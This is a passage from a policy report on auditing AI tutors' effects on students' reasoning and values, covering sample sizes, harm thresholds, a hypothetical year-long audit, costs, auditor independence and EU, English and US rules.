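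The ALEKS study is therefore strong evidence that students changed how they practise and suggestive evidence that they learned less. It can't show which chatbot was responsible. An auditor could use the same method for a single tutor that covers only some topics, by comparing those topics with the others before and after a school adopts it. Adding more randomly chosen questions to each test would make the result more precise. The graph problems may soon stop being a good comparison, because AI agents that operate a browser can increasingly solve them too.

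### How many students an audit needs

If a tutor's true effect is exactly two standard errors from zero, a trial has only about an even chance of finding it, since luck makes roughly half of all estimates smaller than the true effect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance, which they call 80% power. That requires the effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, where 1.96 is for the usual 5% standard of significance and 0.84 is for the power. To detect a loss of 0.05 SD when lots decide for each student separately, an audit needs

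students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

Schools will often want to assign whole classes, which takes more students because classmates tend to get similar scores. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15 and each class has 25 students, the audit has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

That makes about 29,000 students, or 1,160 classes, in each group.

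Earlier test scores bring this down, because they predict much of the difference between students that has nothing to do with the tutor. Suppose they explain half of the variation within classes and 80% of the variation between them:

| How the auditor assigns the tutor | Students per group without earlier scores | Students per group with earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Student by student | 6,300 | 2,900 |
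| In classes of 25 | 29,000 | 7,400 |

Adjusting for earlier scores helps most when the audit compares whole classes, because last year's results already explain much of the difference between classes. The earlier scores must date from before the students got the tutor, or the adjustment may remove part of any harm from the estimate.

Assuming the same intraclass correlation and no earlier scores, the Maryland trial by Liu and colleagues, which had 30 instructors, could reliably have detected only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger. If Estonia had randomly chosen 77 of its 154 schools to get the app a year early, it could have detected effects as small as about 0.08 SD with good earlier scores, so even a national experiment in a small country would probably fail to detect a loss of 0.05 SD.

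### Choosing a harm threshold

A reasonable threshold for a year of tutoring is an average loss of 0.05 SD on the unaided test among students offered the tutor. Kraft found that the median gain from an education programme is 0.10 SD a year, according to Goblins, so a tutor at the threshold would cancel half of a typical programme's benefit. If students lost this much every year and the losses added up, they would be 0.25 SD behind after five years, about as much as American students lost in mathematics during the pandemic. No one has established that losses add up like this. A school could defend a stricter threshold for young children or a looser one for a skill it cares less about. Shifts in values need their own threshold, for example 0.1 SD.

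The plan has to specify in advance which effect will be treated as the main result. Oreopoulos and Low reported two gains for the Khanmigo programme, and Khan Academy chose to "anchor on" the larger, 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. A developer whose tutor did harm would have good reason to emphasize the smaller estimate of that harm.

With 6,300 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about 0.035 SD. If the estimated loss is greater than 0.035 SD, the whole interval lies below zero and the auditor flags the tutor. If the estimate is any gain, or a loss smaller than 0.015 SD, the interval excludes a loss as large as 0.05 SD and the auditor can clear the tutor for that year. A loss between these two values is inconclusive, and the audit needs more students. A tutor with no effect has about an 80% chance of being cleared.

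It is easy to declare two kinds of tutoring equivalent if the margin is wide. Northcutt and colleagues called AI and human tutoring equivalent if the difference was within 0.25 SD of students' learning gains. That margin may be narrow enough for someone choosing between the two, but an auditor who used it could pass a tutor that does several times as much harm as the audit's threshold allows.

### False alarms

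In a continuing audit, the auditor will want to look at the results as they come in. As noted earlier, five looks at the usual 5% standard give a harmless tutor about a 14% chance of a false alarm. (Five entirely separate studies would bring it to 23%. The looks overlap, since each one includes all the earlier data.)

Sequential methods correct this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Under a widely used rule from the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, the five results would raise an alarm only at 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 standard errors from zero, respectively, instead of 1.96 each time. The overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%, and the audit needs only about 3% more students. The early looks can catch a very large loss in time to stop it but will miss a modest one. Repeated looks also weaken Khan Academy's 95% rule unless its software corrects for them.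 A useless change would pass about one time in 20 if Khan Academy checked once, and more often if it adopted the change as soon as the figure crossed 95%.

The number of tutors creates a similar problem. Imagine that auditors test 200 tutors, of which 20 lower students' scores by 0.05 SD and the rest do nothing. Each audit has 80% power and a 5% chance of flagging a harmless tutor:

true flags = 20 × 0.80 = 16

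false flags = 180 × 0.05 = 9

More than a third of the flagged tutors would be harmless. (If the 5% covers chance gains as well as chance losses, only four or five harmless tutors would appear to do harm.) Publishing all the flagged tutors as harmful products would be unfair to the developers of the harmless ones, and schools would soon stop trusting the list.

A follow-up study of each flagged tutor would rule out most false alarms. If all 25 flagged tutors go through a second, equally powerful study with different students, about 13 of the harmful ones and fewer than one of the harmless ones will fail again. A larger follow-up with 95% power would confirm about 15 harmful tutors. The auditors would still have missed four harmful tutors in the first round, but they could catch them in the next year's audit. If the harm continued, they would miss only about one harmful tutor in 25 two years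 in a row.

Testing more tutors also raises the chance of the opposite error, clearing one by luck. Northcutt and colleagues tested individual AI tutors for equivalence to human tutors without correcting for the number of tests. One passed at p = 0.044 and cost 918 times less than a human tutor per percentage point gained. If a dozen tutors all fell just outside the equivalence margin, there would be a nearly even chance of at least one passing by luck, so the p = 0.044 result needs a follow-up too.

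### One tutor through a school year

Larkspur is a hypothetical homework tutor for mathematics and essays. A group of school districts wants to give it to the 18,000 eighth-graders in 720 classes. Over the summer, the auditor registers the plan, gets parents' consent, and then draws lots within each school to decide which classes get Larkspur first. Half of the classes get it in September, and the other half wait until November of the following year.

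All students take a supervised test without AI in September, January, May and the following October. The auditor divides the 5% chance of a false alarm into 0.5% for January, 2.5% for May and 2% for October. The O'Brien–Fleming rule doesn't quite fit because it is meant for new data arriving in steps, and here the same students sit every test. After adjusting for earlier scores, 360 classes in each group give the May test 80% power to detect a loss of 0.05 SD.

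By November, 60% of the students offered Larkspur use it every week. If take-up were as low as Robinson and colleagues found for a reading tutor, the auditor would have to report Larkspur as untested. Anonymous forms show that 45% of the students in the waiting classes do homework with another chatbot, so the audit compares Larkspur with ordinary life, in which many students already use AI. In January the Larkspur classes are 0.02 SD behind. An alarm that early would require a loss of about 0.045 SD, so the audit continues.

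In February the developer releases an update that makes Larkspur reply faster. The auditor's scripted students now get a full solution before trying the problem in 27% of conversations, up from 12%. Under the plan, half of the Larkspur classes, chosen by lot, keep the old version until the summer, and the others get the update. Splitting the classes can show whether the update caused any loss, but the audit's power to detect a loss of 0.05 SD from the updated version falls to about 60%.

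Homework marks rise after the update and teachers are pleased. In May, the classes with the updated version score 0.08 SD lower on the unaided test than the waiting classes (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.12). This is 1.6 marks on a test with an SD of 20. Most of the loss is on transfer problems. The classes with the old version score 0.01 SD lower than the waiting classes. An anonymous questionnaire on contested topics shows a difference of 0.02 SD in students' average views. The confidence interval excludes the 0.1 SD threshold, and the spread of opinion is the same in both groups. The auditor flags the update for its effect on reasoning and reports no sign of value steering.

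The follow-up needs different students, but it would be wrong to give new classes a version that probably harms them. The auditor therefore goes to other districts that already use the updated version and, in September, returns 275 of their 550 classes, chosen at random, to the old one. By December, these classes score 0.06 SD higher than the rest, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.10. That is slightly less than the 0.07 SD gap between the versions in May. A smaller second estimate is normal when the first was large enough to prompt a follow-up.

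In the October test, the original classes with the update are still 0.05 SD behind after the summer, so being without a familiar tool in May does not fully explain the loss. The auditor can now report that the update, rather than Larkspur as a whole, causes a loss larger than the threshold. The waiting classes get the old version in November.

### Cost

This audit would be expensive. At an invented price of €5 per test, giving 18,000 students four tests each would cost €360,000, before the follow-up and the auditor's salary. That is €20 per student, while Estonia's pilot year has a budget of €4 million, or about €200 per student. If a million students use the tutor, the tests would cost 36 cents per user. Schools could save much of this by using supervised exams they already hold.

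Doing the same for 200 tutors would cost €72 million, which nobody is likely to pay. But students mostly use a few products, so auditors could study those in full and run only behaviour tests on the rest. They could then do a full study of any tutor that failed the tests and of a few randomly chosen tutors that passed. Schools can't withhold the most popular chatbots from students, so auditors would have to use weaker designs for those, such as the ALEKS comparison.

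### Withholding a useful tool

Parents may object that a holdout denies some children a good tutor. Estonia chose national coverage from the first day so that every student would have the same access. The objection is strong once there is good evidence that a tutor helps, but there is no such evidence yet for most tutors.

The holdout can also be small. If an auditor assigns students one by one, a holdout of 3,500 of 35,000 students gives the same precision as two groups of 6,300, even without earlier scores. If the tutor is as good as the Tennessee programme, those 3,500 students miss a gain of about 0.07 SD for a year and then get the tutor. If the tutor does harm and nobody checks, it harms all 35,000 students every year.

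Where even that is unacceptable, half the classes could have the tutor for mathematics and the other half for science, and then swap. Every student gets some help, and each half serves as the other's comparison group. This design would hide any harm that spreads from one subject to the other, such as a general habit of giving up early, so it suits tests of particular skills better than tests of broad reasoning.

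### Slow results for models that change quickly

Larkspur's auditor took about ten months after the update to confirm the result, and a developer may release several models in that time. Harrison and colleagues call an AI tutor a "moving intervention" and recommend running many short randomised trials, repeating them with new versions, schools and topics, and combining the results as they accumulate.

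Short trials help, but each one is imprecise. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD with 80% power would take about 18 trials the size of the Medly trial, and more if the effect varied between versions. Four-week trials would miss losses that develop slowly, however many an auditor combined, so they are better for choosing between features than for ruling out harm from a tutor.

A year-long holdout remains useful when the model changes, because it measures how the tutor, with all its updates, affected students, and schools get those updates too. Some findings also outlast the model. Harrison and colleagues point out that a tutor's interface and model change fastest, while its teaching features, such as feedback and hints, may be more stable. If Larkspur did harm because it gave solutions before students had tried, that result is still a reason for concern about any later version that does the same.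 A finding of no harm should expire sooner. If behaviour tests show that a new version gives away many more answers, last year's finding no longer applies to it.

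## Who would run the audits and what they could require

In the Larkspur example, the auditor gets a developer to keep half the classes on an old version, collects test scores from several districts and publishes a finding unfavorable to the developer. No law in the EU, England or the United States yet gives an auditor the power to do all of this. Governments could compel developers to share the logs they hold and schools to share exam results, but most of their rules so far cover other subjects.

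### Four possible auditors

| Auditor | Access to data | Independence | Skill | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All logs and versions, few exam results | Sells the tutor | Strong in software tests, uneven in education trials | Can change the tutor the same day |
| School system | Exam results, and logs if the contract provides them | May not want to admit a bad purchase | Usually limited | Can change settings or end the contract |
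| Independent evaluator | Only what others hand over | Good, unless the developer chooses and pays | Strong | Can only publish |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | No sales to protect, but open to political pressure | Would have to hire it | Could order changes, given a law |

Developers should test the behaviour of every new version, even if others audit it too. But a developer can't tell whether a student who used the tutor in March could do the work alone in June unless a school supplies the results. School systems have those results, and some will publish unfavourable findings about their own tutor, as the University of Maryland did, but few have staff who could design a trial with hundreds of classes.

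Independent evaluators, such as university groups and research firms, have the right skills, but their independence depends on who hires them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

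Developers could pay for audits of AI tutors through a shared fund, though nobody has set one up. Each developer would contribute according to how many students it has, and the fund would assign the evaluators and have a second team re-mark a sample of the tests. A regulator could run the fund, but governments aren't always neutral. In Estonia, for example, an AI tutor is part of a national programme, and a ministry that has promoted a tutor has its own reasons to hope for good results.

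### What EU law covers

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. The duties were meant to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one standard as published.

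Even then, these duties probably won't apply to most AI tutors. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would count a system as evaluating learning outcomes only if its assessments feed into a grade or qualification. Tutoring systems that give feedback along the way would not be high-risk. Tools that students choose for themselves would also not be high-risk, unless they lead to a recognised credential. But a learning assistant would be high-risk if teachers used its end-of-unit reports to help decide grades. A tutor's effect on students' reasoning would therefore not make it high-risk.

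The final guidelines may differ. The Commission has said it will adopt them by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The exclusion could also be challenged, because the Act's wording includes evaluating outcomes to "steer the learning process", which fairly describes a tutor that marks one exercise and uses the result to choose the next.

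Even high-risk status would not guarantee an audit of learning. Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, developers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping, human oversight and risk management. A developer could do this without ever testing students without the tutor. A regulator might argue that a serious loss of reasoning ability damages the right to education and so belongs in risk management, but nobody can test that argument until the duties apply.

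The European Commission has already considered whether to add some AI tutors to the high-risk list. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, concluded that systems for independent learning mostly don't belong there, partly because the Commission found limited evidence of high risk and no incidents. Its main source on incidents was an OECD database built largely from news coverage. A tutor that lowers each student's test score by one mark would never appear in such a database, so the absence of incidents is very weak evidence about this kind of harm.

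Four months later, *Friend or foe?* (2026), from the European Commission's education department, reported that students who take AI output at face value can learn less. It bases this on experiments and adds that PISA 2025 confirmed it, but that claim is too strong because the survey only compares users with non-users. The two documents are consistent, because a tool can lower learning without posing a "high risk" in the legal sense. Together they suggest the Commission should look at evidence from trials, as well as reported incidents, at its next yearly review.

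On values, the Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, materially distorts people's behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An unintended slant that shifts opinions on immigration by 0.1 SD would probably fail more than one of these conditions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

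### England's standards

England comes closest to asking for an audit. In January 2026 the government updated the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for AI in schools and colleges. The department expects experts in child safety and education to continuously monitor how a product affects learners' development. It says developers should publish a "child-development impact plan" with outcome measures and review dates. It also says products should give hints before solutions, show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt, and report to teachers how often students ask the system to do their thinking.

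These standards cover effects on reasoning, but they don't require most of what would make the monitoring trustworthy, such as an unaided test, a comparison group, a harm threshold or experts independent of the developer. They are guidance for suppliers and schools, carry no penalties of their own, and don't cover a student using ChatGPT at home. They also turn one theory of good tutoring into a rule, and Cao's result suggests a product could follow it and still teach less well. The department says it may change the list as research develops.

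On values, the department expects products not to flatter, deceive, show unjustified confidence or press students to conform. Its standards include nothing about political or moral views, so a tutor could consistently put one side of an argument first, in polite and cautious language, without breaching them.

Suppliers can declare their own compliance. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026) published a table of how it met each standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped the department develop the standards, and much of the section on cognitive development doesn't apply to its AI platform, which is for teachers. But no developer of a student tutor could have measured an effect on children's development in nine days. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet the new standards.

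### American rules on evidence and chatbots

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 sets the main American rule on evidence, ranking programmes in four tiers. The top tier requires a well-designed randomised trial with a significant benefit, the second a comparison without random assignment, and the third a correlational study that adjusts for differences between students. The fourth requires only a research-based rationale and an effort to study the effects. Some federal grants for struggling schools must go to programmes in the top three tiers, but a district can use other money to buy a tutor with no supporting evidence.

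The tiers reward benefits, so they aren't designed to find harm, and they don't cover effects on values. Ratings also don't expire, so one good trial of a 2024 model could support purchases in 2027, when the developer may have replaced both the model and its instructions.

Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026) reports that state legislators are still catching up with AI in schools. In March 2026, Utah passed a law requiring its board of education to study software in public schools, according to EdSurge's *Screen Time Concerns Lead to Backlash Against Edtech Vetting Process* (2026). The state also has a small precedent for outside audits in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 322*, which lists among required reports an evaluation of early reading software by the state board and an independent evaluator.

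The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to educational technology products* (2026) began as a bill to make providers register every year and have the state certify products before schools used them. The House removed the fines for uncertified products and passed a version that calls for a report on certification by November 2027. The criteria under discussion include a product's advantages over non-digital methods, which could be read to cover learning. The clean text, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.650* (2026), applies to products in use at a school "with or without a contract", wording that could help anyone who wants to include general chatbots.

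The newest chatbot laws are about safety. California's package of laws limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

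| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effects on reasoning | Effects on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Start in December 2027, and most tutors would be exempt | No specific test | No |
| EU ban on manipulation | In force | No | Only manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| England's product standards | Guidance | Yes, but with no set method | Flattery and deception, not political or moral slant |
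| US evidence tiers | Required for some federal grants | Benefits only, with no later check | No |
| Utah software study | Law | Possibly, depending on the study | Not specified |
| Vermont bill | Passed by the House | Possibly, through later certification | Not specified |
| California and New York chatbot laws | Signed | No, mainly safety and time online | No |

### Precedents in medicine, education and AI

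After regulators approve a drug, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to them. These reports are good at revealing rare, distinctive injuries. In 1961 doctors in Australia and Germany linked thalidomide to an unusual malformation of babies' limbs, and Britain set up its Yellow Card reporting scheme three years later. Reports work badly when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. When an elderly patient taking the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) had a heart attack, the doctor had no particular reason to suspect the drug. Rofecoxib was sold from 1999 until 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a randomised trial of about 2,600 people found that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events (Bresalier et al., 2005).

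A tutor that weakens reasoning resembles the second case. If 16% of students normally fail an exam, a loss of 0.05 SD would raise that to about 17%, or from 4 students to 4.3 in a class of 25, which no teacher could notice. Schools should still have somewhere to report false statements and one-sided answers, because people can recognise those. For gradual losses, the better model is the US drug regulator's Sentinel system, which searches insurance and medical records for harms that nobody has reported. The comparison with medicine is weak in two ways, because tutors, unlike drugs, change after release and have no licence that a regulator could suspend.

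The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, pays for school programmes, appoints an evaluator independent of the people who run each one, and publishes the evaluation plan in advance and the result whatever it is. An audit should copy all of this. But the foundation mostly tests programmes whose developers want a trial, and it can't make a school stop using one that fails. Its trials are also slow for a product that changes as often as an AI tutor.

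Some AI companies have recently given outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. A month later, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

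An evaluator with this access at a tutoring company could read unpublished internal comparisons, which outside researchers can't. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but an AI company, unlike a bank, can turn its evaluators away. METR's staff study the risks of the models themselves. An inside evaluator of a tutor would also need exam results from schools to see what students can do without the tutor.

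### Access to records

A school can give each student a random code so that the auditor can match conversations with exam scores. The developer attaches the code to the student's logs, the school attaches it to the test scores, and the auditor receives both files but not the list of names. Conversations can still reveal who a student is, because students mention friends, illnesses and trouble at home. The auditor can avoid collecting most of these details by running its classification software on the developer's computers and keeping only counts, such as how often students got a solution before trying the problem. Teachers would then check a small sample of conversations with the names removed.

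The auditor also has to know that the logs are complete. One could test this by holding conversations through ordinary student accounts and checking whether they appear in the logs, though no one yet does this for tutors. If a developer left out 1% of conversations at random, 300 planted ones would give the auditor a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. A dishonest developer would leave out the embarrassing ones, so the planted conversations should include many in which the tutor gives the student the full answer. The same accounts can be used to check the version history. If the replies to a fixed set of questions change suddenly on a day with no recorded update, the developer should have to explain why.

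School contracts don't cover chatbots that students use through their own accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines for studies of risks to society. Extending that right to any AI product with many users under 18 would cover these chatbots too.

### Consent and privacy

Scripted tests of the tutor don't need anyone's consent, because no child takes part. American privacy law lets a school share students' test scores without asking parents if the study aims to improve teaching and a written agreement limits how researchers use the data. Questions about students' views fall under the stricter limits on surveys of political and religious beliefs.

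England's standards require products to log prompts and replies, but the Department for Education also expects developers not to use information from monitoring for any other purpose. This is an obstacle to auditing, so the department should add an exception for independent audits.

California's new laws let families opt out of school laptops, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). An auditor there should settle which families are opting out, and whether parents consent, before assigning classes.

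Students also need a promise that nobody will use the audit's records to punish them for cheating. Without one, those who copy most will switch to a chatbot on their phones, and the logs will understate how much copying goes on. England's requirement to tell teachers about offloading carries the same risk.

### Freedom to publish

The contract should give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out factual errors, but no right to stop publication. Redactions should cover only students' data and genuine trade secrets, and the report should mark each one. The developer also shouldn't be able to end the audit early, because an evaluator who expects to lose access after an unfavorable report has a reason to soften it.

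Districts could write audit requirements into their purchase contracts without waiting for a new law. A small district has little bargaining power with a large company, but a group of districts that buys together could insist on them. If a developer refused, the districts could list its tutor as unaudited and buy another.

### From a changed setting to withdrawal

The response should depend on how strong the evidence is as well as how large the harm is:

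| Finding | Response | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour test finds a fault | Turn on hints or correct the instructions | School or developer |
| A first study crosses the harm threshold | Tell schools, pause the rollout, start a follow-up | School system |
| A follow-up confirms the loss | Return to an older version, or use the tutor only in supervised lessons | Developer, or school system by contract |
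| The loss continues after these changes | Withdraw the tutor | School system, or a regulator with new powers |

Pausing a rollout after one study will sometimes delay a harmless tutor, since more than a third of the flags in the earlier example were false. A pause of a few months is tolerable if schools keep the version they already have. A public accusation is harder to undo, so the auditor should say when a result is unconfirmed.

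Before withdrawing a tutor, a school should find out what students will use instead. If they would switch to a more harmful chatbot, withdrawal makes things worse, and supervised practice without AI would protect them better than a ban. Schools can't withdraw a general chatbot, but a regulator could require a study mode as the default on minors' accounts. That would need new law in most places, and the study mode would need to be audited too.

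### Should a state audit a tutor's effect on values?

The case for government audits of how an AI tutor handles politics is that a company already influences what the tutor says, and that company answers to its customers and shareholders. Parents can't check a million conversations the way they can check a textbook. A slant too small to notice in any one conversation may still shift the average student's views, and only a large comparison could detect it. Governments in many countries, including England, already regulate political teaching, and it would be strange to exempt a tutor that pupils consult more often than their teachers.

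Opponents fear that the auditor would have to decide what counts as balanced, and that a government would decide in its own favour. China's textbook reform shows that a government can set out to change students' politics and succeed. Cantoni and colleagues measured that effect with a survey much like the one an auditor would use to check whether a tutor steers students' opinions. A ministry with yearly figures on how each tutor shifts those opinions could choose the tutor whose effects it likes.

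People in democracies also disagree about what counts as neutral. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", and the order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to it. Supporters thought the order would correct a bias in the models, but critics thought the government was imposing its own. The order covered federal purchases, not schools, but a government auditor of AI tutors would face the same argument each time a different party took power.

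Both sides describe a real danger, and dividing the work among the state, a panel and the auditor would reduce both dangers. The state could require an audit of values and make sure someone pays for it. It shouldn't write the questions, choose the contested topics, hold pupils' answers or order a tutor to change its position. A panel with varied political views could choose the topics, and the auditor could publish results for several rival lists of topics so that readers can see whether the verdict depends on the list used. The main tests should compare how a tutor treats opposing sides, since an auditor can show that the tutor gives one side fewer arguments without having to decide which side is correct.

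The audit would still involve political judgments, such as whether two topics are comparable, or whether climate change is settled and immigration policy isn't. A government could also fill the panel with its allies. Publishing the questions and the tutor's replies after each round would let opponents repeat the tests with their own topics.

Governments should be most cautious about penalties. In the United States, a state that fined a company for its chatbot's political slant would risk a First Amendment challenge, while a school district has much more freedom to choose what it buys. If an audit finds that a tutor steers students' values, the safest response is to publish the finding and let schools and parents act on it. If the government sponsored the tutor, the evaluators should come from outside the country or report to the legislature, because the danger of political control is greatest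 in that case.
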